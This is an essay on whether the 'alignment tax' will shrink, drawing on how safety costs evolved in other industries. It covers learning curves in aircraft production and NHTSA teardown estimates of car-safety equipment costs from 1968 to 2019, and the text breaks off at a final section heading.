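# How safety costs in other industries fell as techniques matured, and what that implies for the alignment tax

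## What a safety cost is and how the argument from other industries runs

The cost of making a product safe can rise or fall as an industry gains experience. Airbags became cheaper to make as carmakers fitted them to more models, but pressurized-water reactors, the most common type of nuclear power plant, became more expensive to build in the United States and France as utilities ordered more of them.

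The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests takes extra money, computing power and time, and so does monitoring the model once people use it. Researchers call this extra cost the alignment tax. Most developers will probably accept it without much argument if it falls, as the cost of airbags did, but some will be tempted to skip the safety work if it rises, as the cost of nuclear reactors did.

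### What counts as a safety cost

A safety measure is a part, procedure, test or design choice that a maker adopts to reduce harm. Its safety cost is whatever the maker or user gives up to have it, compared with the same product without the measure.

Part of a safety cost is unit cost, which recurs with every product made or every use of it. Each airbag, for example, needs its own inflator. Part is fixed cost, which a company pays once per design, regardless of how many units it makes. A crash-test programme that costs $20 million adds $200 to each car if the company sells 100,000 cars, and $20 if it sells a million. The fixed cost per car can therefore fall tenfold even if safety techniques don't improve.

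Delay is also a cost, since a product that waits a year for approval earns nothing in that year. Lost performance is another, as when heavier doors make a car burn more fuel. A company can often swap one form of cost for another, for instance by buying lighter, more expensive steel to save fuel. A record that covers only one form of cost can then show a fall even though the total has not changed.

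### Four quantities that "cheaper" can refer to

A hypothetical carmaker's car costs $12,000 to make. Its safety target, the level of safety a product must reach, is to pass a frontal crash test. The company meets that target with a $400 airbag and a $200 reinforced frame.

Twenty years later, adjusted for inflation, the airbag costs $200. Engineers have redesigned the frame, so the reinforcement costs only $40. The law now also requires side-impact protection and automatic braking, which add $660. The car itself is larger and better equipped, and costs $18,000.

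| Quantity | Year 1 | Year 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one measure (the airbag) | $400 | $200 | down 50% |
| Cost of a fixed safety target (the original frontal test) | $600 | $240 | down 60% |
| Total safety bill (all safety measures in one car) | $600 | $900 | up 50% |
| Total safety bill as a share of the car's cost | 5% | 5% | none |

All four rows describe the same car, but someone could quote a row to show that safety had become cheaper, more expensive or neither. The cost of meeting the fixed target fell further than the cost of the airbag because the company could redesign the frame as well as buy cheaper parts. The share held steady only because the car became more expensive. If the car had still cost $12,000, the same $900 would have been 7.5% of it.

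Which row matters depends on the decision. A regulator checking whether an old rule has become a burden needs the cost of the fixed target. A company worried about a rival that ignores safety needs the total bill, and especially its share of the product's cost, because that share is roughly the rival's price advantage.

### The alignment tax

An aligned AI system is, roughly, one that reliably tries to do what the people responsible for it intend. The alignment tax is the extra cost of such a system over an unaligned one. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Alignment Tax* includes developers' time, extra computing power and reduced performance in this cost, as well as money.

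Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, sorted these costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the winter of 2022–23. Performance taxes are losses of ability compared with the unaligned model. Development taxes are the effort and expense of the alignment work, and time-to-deployment taxes are the delay before release. Leike also proposed a way to put lost performance into a common unit, by asking how much extra computing the aligned model needs to catch up. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for that case, which counts the first answer as an extra.)

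Machine-learning papers often use the term more narrowly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a difference between two test scores:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on a set of general-ability tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. A model that scores 70 before and 67 after has a tax of 3 points. The formula does not include engineers' time or computing power. One standard remedy for lost ability is to mix general training data back in during safety training, but Sun and colleagues note that this uses more computing power. It lowers the tax as they define it while adding computing costs that the formula leaves out.

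Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, seems to have coined the phrase "alignment tax" for an idea that came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the earliest use to a talk Christiano gave at a San Francisco conference on 29 August 2019. In the talk, he described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Some references give 2020 instead; the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* lists the talk under 3 April 2020, when it appeared in print. Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time*, published in February 2017, contains the idea but describes it as added development time and doesn't use the word "tax". It is unclear whether Christiano had that page in mind.

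The alignment tax could range from zero to prohibitive, though hardly anyone expects either extreme. If it is zero, aligning a system requires nothing extra, and nobody has a reason to release an unaligned one. *What is an alignment tax* describes a prohibitive tax as one where an aligned system would take forever to build, need infinite computing power or be useless.

When several developers sell models of similar ability, customers can switch to whichever is cheaper or more capable, so a developer with a large alignment tax loses business to one that skips the safety work. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, because customers who rent a model over the internet can easily change supplier.

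The significance of such a percentage depends on the cost it is measured against, though. Leike also considered AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory and so don't compete for customers. Suppose the computing for that research would cost 1% of what the next model costs to develop. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which the whole project could bear even though the tax is enormous relative to the research.

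Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Developers can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. The precedents from other industries are mainly relevant to whether researchers can reduce it.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. In several other industries, safety measures began expensive and became cheap.
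2. Identifiable mechanisms caused the fall, among them the learning curve, in which unit cost drops by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output.
3. The same mechanisms will act on the methods that make AI systems safe.
4. The safety target for AI will not rise faster than the costs fall.

Therefore the alignment tax will shrink.

The first three premises are about the cost of one measure, or at best of a fixed target. The conclusion is about a total bill, because the alignment tax adds up everything that separates an aligned system from an unaligned one. Only the fourth premise connects them. In the simplest model the bill is

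B = n × c

where n is the amount of protection the target demands and c is the cost of each unit of protection. If c falls by 20% a year, n can grow by up to 25% a year before the bill starts to rise, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The invented carmaker cut the cost of its original target by 60%. Its bill rose by half anyway, because the law came to demand 3.75 times as much protection (0.4 × 3.75 = 1.5).

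For AI, the fourth premise seems the hardest to defend, since more capable systems can fail in more ways and do more damage when they fail. Whether it holds depends largely on what kind of problem alignment is. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* contrasts fire-resistant building materials, which keep working as buildings get larger, with computer security, where each advance in the technology creates new ways to attack.

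A defender of the argument can make the weaker claim that the tax will shrink as a share of an AI system's cost. That could be true even if the tax rises in absolute terms, as long as development budgets rise faster. This weaker claim might be enough if the concern is competition between developers.

### Who makes the argument, and who denies it

The four premises are a reconstruction. Writers on AI supply pieces of the argument, and most of them discuss how safe other industries became rather than what that safety cost.

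Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, comes nearest to making this argument. In remarks gathered in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he predicts that AI will become safe as cars and airplanes did, through iterative refinement, and that mistakes along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. In TIME's 2023 interview, *Yann LeCun*, his example is the airliner, which took decades of careful engineering to become very safe. TIME's editors added a note that this process of trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun does not discuss what safety costs, and his account would be the same if each gain in airliner safety had cost more than the one before. His account does show that the third premise has a condition, because refinement by trial and error requires errors that people survive and can study. Yudkowsky's analogies start from the opposite case,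 such as a space probe that nobody can repair after launch.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that AI safety will not "take care of itself." He is responding to a related view, that safety improves with resources, as other AI abilities do, and that people will spend what is needed once the stakes are high. Barak grants that there is some truth in this but objects that it would take too long. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, and he does not expect us to have 50 years with AI. Aviation also had a clear measure of success, a safe landing, while a general-purpose AI system has no single equivalent.

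Barak does not forecast the safety cost, but proposes in the essay that developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. Under that rule, the computing power used for safety grows in proportion to the total and its share never falls, so Barak is planning for a world in which even the weaker conclusion is false.

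Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a fairly relaxed position by a different argument. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists industries in which firms once competed by neglecting safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They argue that those races ended when regulation made firms bear the costs of poor safety. This explanation of why companies paid for safety holds whether or not safety became cheaper, because a cost that every competitor must bear puts none of them at a disadvantage. If they are right, the size of the alignment tax matters less than the four-premise argument assumes, at least where regulators can see the harm and trace it to a product. They concede that social media, where harm is much harder to trace, has gone differently.

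Other writers use the same industries to show that safety is expensive. In *Aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project to build an advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer if that is less. The supporting cases include rockets, the secure operating system OpenBSD and NASA software that, by Yudkowsky's account, cost 100 times the usual amount per line of code. These are rough analogies, offered from general knowledge, and each describes the cost at only one date, so they don't show whether it was rising or falling. The estimate also compares two projects that share the same stock of ideas, whereas the argument from precedent is about what happens as that stock grows. Both could be right, since the tax could be high at any given moment and still fall over the years.

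*Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, a forum post from 2022, describes an alignment tax that rises over time. In what the post calls the automobile model, the first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was a large part of making them useful, so the tax was negative at first. Later measures began to make driving less pleasant, and carmakers now leave out some features that would save many lives because those features would spoil the product. The post is a sketch and gives no cost data. The rise it describes is compatible with a falling price for every existing measure, since makers tend to adopt the cheap and welcome measures first and leave the costly ones for later.

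Leike's post is the only source in this group that reports alignment work taking less effort over time. Aligning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about nine months. By the time of the post, OpenAI could produce a good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. Leike warned against extending this trend to more capable models, because they will do tasks that people struggle to judge, existing techniques will not align them, and the tools to replace those techniques were still being developed.

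## How a safety measure gets cheaper: repetition, standardization and redesign

OpenAI saved time by reusing its alignment data and code. This is a form of standardization, which means using one design, test or rule many times without change. Costs can also fall through repetition, as people get better at making the same thing, or through redesign, when engineers replace a measure with a cheaper one that reaches the same target. People tend to call all three kinds of decline learning curves, but a forecaster has to separate them because the declines stop for different reasons.

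### Repetition

The best-known measurement of repetition comes from aircraft. Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, began studying in 1922 how the cost of an aircraft varied with the number built. In 1936 he reported that the labour per aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Researchers now call this pattern Wright's law and usually write it as

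C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x always multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), which is the progress rate, the fraction of the cost that remains. The learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives a progress rate of about 80% for aircraft assembly, so the learning rate is 20% and b is about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the rest of the run looks like this:

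| Aircraft number | Hours of labour | Hours saved since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | – |
| 2 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| 8 | 51,200 | 12,800 |
| 16 | 40,960 | 10,240 |
| 32 | 32,768 | 8,192 |
| 64 | 26,214 | 6,554 |
| 128 | 20,972 | 5,243 |

The first doubling takes one more aircraft and saves 20,000 hours. The seventh takes 64 more and saves about 5,200.

This makes costs fall slowly in calendar time once annual output is steady. A factory that builds 100 aircraft every year has built 200 after two years, 400 after four, 800 after eight and 1,600 after sixteen. Successive 20% falls in cost therefore take one, two, four and eight years, and the cost drops by only 3% between years ten and eleven, even though the learning rate hasn't changed. A safety measure reaches this stage once every new car has it, because its output can then grow no faster than car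 sales.

Published learning rates do not all refer to the same cost. Wright used the average cost of all the aircraft built so far, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), while many later writers use the cost of the latest unit. In an example of Wright's version from the US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the first ten units average $100 and the progress rate is 90%, so the first twenty average $90. The second ten must then have averaged $80, so taking $90 as the current cost would overstate it by 12.5%.

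Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. The causes Wright listed included more proficient workers, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tools and standard procedures that let less skilled people do the work. Only the first is learning in the everyday sense. Spreading set-up time lowers the fixed cost per unit, and the standard procedures mean that even the founding example of repetition involved some standardization.

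Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber shows what can drive a learning curve. Mishina found in *Learning by New Experiences* that the labour per airframe at Boeing's Seattle plant fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, or by 27.9% per doubling of output. He attributes the gain to the way Boeing ran the plant. Managers split the airframe into smaller sections so that more people could work on it at once, and they cut the time workers spent waiting for parts or reworking parts that did not fit. The time an airframe spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. Workers did not become more skilled over this period, because experienced men had enlisted or become supervisors, and Boeing reached its peak efficiency largely with people who had held a factory job for only a year or two. The aircraft did not get simpler either, since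 the army kept asking for more guns.

The price the government paid for a B-17 fell from $242,200 to $144,824, or about 40%. This was much less than the fall in the labour needed to build one, partly because materials made up so much of the cost. A learning rate for labour is a useful guide to total cost only if labour is most of that cost. The rate also depends on the kind of work. Hirschmann gives learning rates of about 20% where three-quarters of the work is assembly by hand, 15% where half of it is, and 10% where machines set the pace for three-quarters of it.

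Learning rates can also decline as output grows. Goff, in *Understanding learning curves*, explains that this happens because parts of a product get cheaper at different rates. Suppose a $100 device contains $50 of assembly work with a 20% learning rate and $50 of raw material that never gets cheaper. The first doubling of output cuts the total cost by 10% and the fifth cuts it by less than 6%, and the total never falls below $50.

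### Whether output causes the fall

Wright's law fits a wide range of products fairly well. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on cost and production records for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past date, then compared its forecasts with the actual later costs. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year regardless of output. A formula based only on annual output, which represents economies of scale, was slightly worse over short periods.

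The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas, so knowing the technology helps a forecaster much more than choosing the best formula. The sample also favours products that lasted, because it includes only those with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures.

A formula that ignores output can do almost as well as one based on it when cost falls and cumulative output grows at steady exponential rates. Suppose a product's cost falls by 7% a year for reasons unrelated to how many units anyone makes, while cumulative output doubles every three years. After three years the cost is 0.93³, or about 80%, of what it was, so a chart of cost against cumulative output shows a 20% learning rate even though output did not cause the decline. In general, if cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative output grows exponentially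 at rate g, cost follows Wright's law with b = m/g. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out this relation in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that it held closely across their data.

To tell whether costs fall with cumulative output (Wright's law) or with time (Moore's law), researchers need output that speeds up and slows down, which is rare. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found that output grew smoothly and exponentially for most of the 51 products it studied, and that the two formulas performed about equally well. Forecasters still use both. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), for example, uses three versions of Wright's law and one of Moore's.

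Higher output can also be a result of lower costs, since a lower price brings more buyers. Research spending complicates the relationship further, because companies spend more on improving products they expect to make in quantity. In one chemical company, the products whose costs followed output most closely also had their own research projects. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, objects that the standard curve explains the whole fall in cost by deployment, which hides the separate mechanisms at work in each component.

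The best evidence that higher output does lower costs comes from the Second World War, when military need set demand, and production rose steeply and then fell. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) assembled 152 monthly records of labour productivity and cost data for more than 500 American military products. They attribute roughly half of the fall in costs to experience with each product and half to a general trend over time. Ford's M-20 armoured car illustrates the effect of experience. Its monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour per vehicle kept falling.

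When Boeing cut B-17 production back, the labour per airframe rose again, to 21,357 hours in December 1944. Mishina concluded that the earlier gains had come from pushing the plant to new rates of output, and that cumulative output had contributed little. The wartime study did not find that pattern across its larger set of products. Its estimate is also limited, because it counts as "experience" anything that grows with a product's output, including research. If the wartime split holds in peacetime, a government that pays to double a product's output early should expect only about half the saving that a fitted curve implies, and that share will vary a lot between products.

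### Standardization

A fixed cost F spread over n units adds F/n to the cost of each. If a hypothetical brake sensor costs $30 million to design and certify and $50 per unit to make, the average cost is $350 for 100,000 units, $200 for 200,000, $125 for 400,000 and $87.50 for 800,000. The average cost falls by 43% with the first doubling, 38% with the second and 30% with the third, whereas under Wright's law it would fall by the same percentage each time.

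The saving depends on the design staying the same. If the company has to pay F a total of k times, the average cost becomes

average cost = u + k × F/n

where u is the $50 it costs to make each sensor. Suppose the regulator changes the test after every 100,000 units, and the company must design and certify a new sensor each time. By 800,000 units it has paid the $30 million eight times, and the average cost is still $350.

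A new design also interrupts repetition. When Boeing moved to the B-17E, the first version it built in large numbers, about 75% of its tools became obsolete, and it set up a new department to make replacements. Hirschmann describes how labour per unit in aircraft assembly jumps when a manufacturer introduces a new model, then falls again along much the same slope. The loss is usually partial. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that some of a commercial aircraft maker's experience carried over from one generation of aircraft to the next, but that experience also faded with time. A rule change can therefore raise a company's costs through both certification and lost practice.

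Manufacturers can lessen this by making changes in batches. Boeing built the B-17 in blocks of about 100 aircraft, and later 200, so that it could introduce many changes at once. A regulator that revises a rule every five years, rather than a little every year, gives companies the same advantage but leaves known faults in place for longer.

The drawback of standardization is that it commits companies to an early design. Suppose someone invents a sensor that costs $30 to make instead of $50, but needs another $30 million of design and certification. The new sensor saves $20 a unit, so the company must sell 1.5 million before the switch pays for itself. If it expects to sell only 800,000 more, it will keep the old sensor. That is the right decision on cost alone, but the calculation leaves out any lives the new sensor would save.

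Industry has long known about this trade-off. *Production and the Industry* (1938), Aircraft Engineering's comment on a lecture by Wright, warned against carrying standardization "to the point of hampering progress." In *Limits of the learning curve*, Abernathy and Wayne (1974) argued that companies that pursue the learning curve become less able to innovate. Committing to one design can also be expensive. At its wartime bomber plant in Willow Run, Michigan, Ford installed permanent steel dies, complex machine tools and moving conveyors for a single aircraft, the B-24. Mishina reports that the plant was highly efficient once it ran, but the war ended before it reached peak capacity.

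Committing early is even riskier with a safety measure, because engineers often learn what it fails to prevent only after people have used it for some time.

### Redesign

Wright's law doesn't cover new designs. Wright assumed no major changes during a production run, and *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. A redesign can remove a cost in one step, as with the hypothetical carmaker's frame reinforcement.

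The first fluid catalytic cracking plant, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels, dates from 1942. Hirschmann reports that by 1955 engineers could build a plant of the same capacity with a third of the steel and, excluding inflation, a third of the investment. He judged that improvements in design had contributed far more to these savings than improvements in construction.

He nevertheless drew a learning curve through the 1942 and 1955 costs and got a progress rate of about 80%. A straight line fits any two points, so this is weak evidence for a learning curve. It does show how easily savings from a redesign can be mistaken for savings from repetition when the record covers few dates.

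Forecasts can be wrong both before and after a new method suddenly cuts the cost. Say a method costs $100 a unit after 1,000 units and has a learning rate of 20%. The curve gives $80 at 2,000 units and does not reach $30 until about 42,000. If someone invents a method that costs $30 at unit 2,000, forecasts from the old curve will have been far too high. But a forecaster who fits a new curve through the drop from $100 to $30 gets a learning rate of 70% and expects the next doubling to bring the cost down to $9. There is no reason to expect another drop that large unless another invention is on the way.

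Redesign can begin before production does. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee on technologies that improved significantly while hardly anyone was making them. This is encouraging for a safety measure that is still too expensive to sell, since research can make it cheaper before there is a market. It also means that sales figures are a poor guide to whether or when the improvement will come.

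### Telling them apart in a cost record

| What to check | Repetition | Standardization | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cost falls | Labour and materials in each unit | Each unit's share of the fixed cost | The part or step that the new method replaces |
| Pattern as output doubles | Roughly the same percentage each time | That share halves each time | A sudden drop, at no particular level of output |
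| Effect of changing the design | Cost jumps, then falls again | The company pays the fixed cost again | The change itself produces the drop |

These checks require separate figures for unit and fixed costs and the dates of design changes. Many records give only a price.

Suppose a safety device costs $400 when its maker has produced 100,000 and $100 when it has produced 800,000. Output has doubled three times, so the fitted learning rate is 37%. But practice may explain only part of that fall. Suppose that at the start, $200 was each unit's share of a $20 million design bill and $200 was the cost of making it. Practice cut the cost of making it by 10% per doubling, to $146. A redesign then cut that to $50 but added a second $20 million design bill, so the two bills spread over 800,000 units come to $50 a unit. Extended over four more doublings, the fitted curve gives a cost of $16. If practice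 keeps cutting the cost of making the device by 10% per doubling and the maker finds no further redesign, the real cost will be $36.

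## Car crash safety: cheaper parts, a larger total bill

For car safety equipment in the United States, there is a cost record that goes deeper than prices. Since the late 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets safety standards for new vehicles, has paid engineers to take cars apart and estimate what the safety parts cost. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, combined those studies into a yearly record that runs from 1968 to 2019. (FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards.)

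Most of the parts that engineers priced more than once became cheaper. The total cost of safety equipment in an average passenger car still rose from $352 to $2,428, in 2019 dollars, because manufacturers added much more of it.

### How NHTSA prices a safety part

In a typical teardown study, engineers compare versions of the same car model built before and after a new standard. They take the relevant parts completely apart, weigh each piece, identify its material and how the factory made it, and estimate the labour and machine time. The cost of the standard is the difference in cost between the two versions, excluding changes the carmaker made for styling or other unrelated reasons.

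These estimates cover variable costs, meaning the materials, labour and factory expenses that grow with each extra unit. To estimate the price a buyer pays, NHTSA multiplies these costs by 1.36 to cover the carmaker's overheads, research and profit, and then by 1.11 for the dealer's margin. The combined multiplier is 1.51, so NHTSA records a part that costs $100 to make at $151.

NHTSA applies this markup, an average across the carmakers' whole business, to every part, so it assigns an airbag that needed extensive crash testing the same proportion of fixed cost as a door mirror. The estimates can also omit one-off costs. For example, a 1968 standard made carmakers move and relabel some dashboard controls, and Simons counts it as free because the redesign added no lasting equipment. The record is a good guide to unit cost but a poor guide to the fixed cost of any particular measure.

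Simons leaves out equipment that every car and light truck already had in 1965, such as drum brakes, a horn and single-speed wipers. Of the $2,428 in 2019, $1,604 (66%) was the cost of meeting federal standards. The other $824 was for equipment that Simons estimates carmakers would have fitted anyway.

That split depends on a rule of thumb. If 30% of new cars had a device when NHTSA first proposed to require it, and all of them have it today, Simons treats 30% of the cost as voluntary and 70% as required. Nobody knows how far the device would have spread without the standard. Antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, went from 11% of new cars in 1990 to 56% in 1994 without any requirement. They then stayed near 60% for a decade and reached 77% in 2007, the year Simons uses as the baseline. Extrapolating from the early 1990s would make nearly all of the later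 cost voluntary, but the decade of little growth suggests that many cars might never have had antilock brakes without a requirement.

Carmakers paid for a lot of safety equipment before any federal rule required it. The voluntary share for passenger cars averaged 45% over the 52 years. Some of this equipment had appeal beyond safety, such as power brakes, which let a driver stop a heavy car with a light push on the pedal.

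### How quickly individual parts got cheaper

Simons could calculate a progress rate for a part if NHTSA had priced it at two dates, by comparing the fall in cost with the growth in cumulative sales. Five technologies had suitable figures.

| Equipment | Progress rate | Learning rate | Doublings of output needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 0.87 | 13% | 5 |
| Adjustable head restraints | 0.91 | 9% | 7 |
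| Driver airbags | 0.93 | 7% | 10 |
| Dual brake cylinders | 0.95 | 5% | 14 |
| Lap and shoulder belts | 0.96 | 4% | 17 |

All five rates are well below the 20% typical of aircraft assembly. Output must reach 32 times its original level to halve the cost of an antilock system, and about 130,000 times to halve that of a seat belt. One likely reason is that machines do much of the work of making car parts. Hirschmann's learning rate for mostly machine-paced work was 10%.

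Antilock brakes had the steepest fall in cost. Engineers priced four-wheel systems three times, at $849 for models from 1989–90, $754 for 1992–94 and $473 for 2004–06. Over the same period, the weight of a system fell from 35 pounds to 11. Redesign probably accounts for much of the saving, because workers getting better at making the same design wouldn't cut its weight by about 70%.

The learning rate also depends on which systems count as output. Simons includes rear-wheel antilock systems, which were common on light trucks, because they use the same components as four-wheel systems. An earlier NHTSA analysis counted only the four-wheel systems and got a learning rate of 10.5% instead of 13%.

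For most other equipment, Simons uses a progress rate of 0.93, the approximate average of the five. One example is the padding that protects people's heads from the car's upper interior. Engineers priced it once, at $16.62 for model year 2001, when carmakers had sold 18 million vehicles with it. Simons used the learning curve to calculate the cost in every other year.

| Model year | Vehicles sold with padding, cumulative | Cost in a car that has it | New cars that have it | Cost per average new car |
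|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3 million | $20.04 | 21% | $4.11 |
| 2001 | 18 million | $16.62 | 63% | $10.54 |
| 2003 | 47 million | $15.03 | 100% | $15.03 |
| 2011 | 168 million | $13.16 | 100% | $13.16 |
| 2019 | 306 million | $12.35 | 100% | $12.35 |

Cumulative output grew about a hundredfold in 20 years, or by 6.7 doublings, and the calculated cost fell by 38%. About two-thirds of that drop came in the first four years. By 2019, a year's sales of 16 million vehicles lowered the cost by only eight cents.

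Between 1999 and 2003 the padding became 25% cheaper, but its average cost per new car (last column) almost quadrupled. This happened because carmakers went from fitting it in a fifth of their cars to fitting it in all of them. The average cost began to fall only once every car had the padding.

### Why the total rose anyway

The total cost of safety equipment followed a similar pattern, except that carmakers kept adding new equipment. The shares in this table are Simons's totals divided by the average price buyers paid, both in 2019 dollars.

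| Year | Total safety bill per average car | Average price paid | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $449 | $18,360 | 2.4% |
| 1980 | $570 | $20,130 | 2.8% |
| 1990 | $912 | $26,547 | 3.4% |
| 2000 | $1,632 | $30,284 | 5.4% |
| 2010 | $2,270 | $29,104 | 7.8% |
| 2019 | $2,428 | $26,385 | 9.2% |

The bill first rose from $352 in 1968 to $607 in 1976, as carmakers added side door beams, better seat belts, and more power brakes and front head restraints. It then fell to $552 by 1985. No major new standard took effect in those years, so little offset the falling cost of equipment cars already had.

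Practice only partly explains that decline. Cars were also getting smaller, so they could use smaller parts. The power booster, which amplifies the driver's push on the brake pedal, weighed 11.6 pounds and cost $76 in 1976. In the downsized models of 1977–82 it weighed 7.9 pounds and cost $56. This change accounts for $14 of the $18 drop in the average bill between 1976 and 1977. Over nine years with hardly any new requirements, and with cars shrinking as well, the bill fell by just 9%.

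From 1986 onwards, new equipment added costs faster than the old equipment got cheaper. Antilock brakes and frontal airbags spread in the early 1990s, tyre-pressure monitors and side airbags between 2006 and 2009, and reversing cameras from 2013 to 2016. Eight kinds of equipment that were rare or absent in 1985 cars made up about $1,670 of the 2019 bill: antilock brakes ($402), frontal airbags ($365), side airbags ($274), tyre-pressure monitors ($156), side-impact structure and padding ($145), reversing cameras ($123), electronic stability control ($103) and stronger roofs ($103).

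The kinds of safety equipment that 1985 cars already had cost about $575 in 2019, slightly more than the entire 1985 bill. But carmakers had improved that equipment, for instance by adding shoulder belts to back seats and devices that tighten front belts in a crash. These upgrades offset any savings on the original designs. It is therefore hard to tell from the record what a fixed safety target, such as the 1985 level of protection, would cost today.

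Voluntary safety features also contributed to the rise. Between 1985 and 1990, the safety cost of an average light truck (a category that includes pickups, vans and SUVs) rose from $399 to $969. The cost of required features rose only from $231 to $235. Almost all of the increase came from voluntary features, mainly rear-wheel antilock brakes.

If unit cost falls by 38%, as calculated for the padding, a carmaker can fit a car with 62% more protection for the same money. Carmakers added far more than that. The first premise of the argument from other industries, that safety measures began expensive and became cheap, holds moderately well for these parts, though most became only somewhat cheaper. The fourth premise, that the safety target will not rise faster than costs fall, was false for American cars after 1985.

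Safety's share of the cost of a car nearly quadrupled between 1970 and 2019, so even the weaker claim, that safety shrinks as a share of the product's cost, does not hold here. Part of the recent increase came from cheaper cars, since the safety bill grew by only 7% after 2010 while the average price paid for a car fell by 9%. The share was smaller for light trucks, at 5.9% of an average price of $38,207. Americans bought about 11.8 million light trucks and 4.6 million cars in 2019, so the share across all new vehicles was about 6.6%.

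### Weak points in the record

The passenger-car record covers 49 technologies over the 52 years, and Simons had measured learning rates for five of them. Most of the other yearly figures come from a single teardown and a borrowed learning rate, as with the padding. The five measured rates rest on only two dates, which are too few to tell whether a cost fell with output, with time or through one good redesign.

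The choice of technologies also favours falling costs. NHTSA had also priced energy-absorbing steering columns, which give way when the driver hits them, at two dates. Their cost rose slightly, and Simons left them out of the average because the technology had changed so much. That is a reasonable ground for exclusion, but Simons kept antilock brakes, which seem to have changed a great deal too. Including steering columns as a sixth technology with a learning rate of zero would lower the average from about 7% to about 6%. One type of rear lap belt also became more expensive, though Simons considered the lap-belt samples too small to give precise rates.

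Simons assumes a learning rate of 2% for roof strength and fuel-system integrity, which together account for about $193 of the 2019 bill. This rate is a judgement rather than a measurement. Carmakers can't meet these requirements with a standard part, so they have to design and test each model separately, and building many copies of one model does little to make the next model cheaper.

None of these doubts changes the direction of the total. Simons recalculated the 2019 bill under several assumptions:

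- If every part had learned as quickly as antilock brakes, the bill would be $2,091, or 7.9% of the car's price.
- If every part had learned as slowly as seat belts, it would be $2,602, or 9.9%.
- If costs had stopped falling after the last teardown of each part, it would be $2,963, or 11.2%.

The lowest of these is still nearly four times the 1985 bill.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. The previous edition, *Cost and Weight Added by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Simons 2017), put the added cost for a 2012 car at $1,929 in 2012 dollars ($2,168 in 2019 dollars). The 2024 edition gives $2,319 for the same model year, largely because its new 1965 baseline includes equipment that every car already had when NHTSA proposed to require it. The first edition, from 2004, did not apply a learning curve.

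The total also omits some safety improvements that saved money. Front disc brakes are less likely than drum brakes to fade on a long descent, and they recover faster after driving through water. A car's front drum brakes cost $225 in the late 1960s. Early disc brakes cost $204, and by 1977–82 better designs and smaller cars had brought that down to $105. Simons does not subtract this saving from the total, because drum brakes belong to the 1965 baseline. When NHTSA compared the rear-door latches of two 1993 minivans, the one that passed its strength test cost $4.62 and the one that failed cost $6.32.

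Other omissions make the total look too small. It leaves out the cost of strengthening car frames to do better in frontal crash tests, because carmakers were also changing the frames to save fuel and cut costs, and Simons saw no practical way to separate the safety part. It also leaves out lane-departure warning and automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. Some 2019 cars had these systems, but NHTSA had not proposed to require them by January 2021, the study's cut-off. The agency adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2024, so a later edition with the same rules would have to count it.

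### What the larger bill bought

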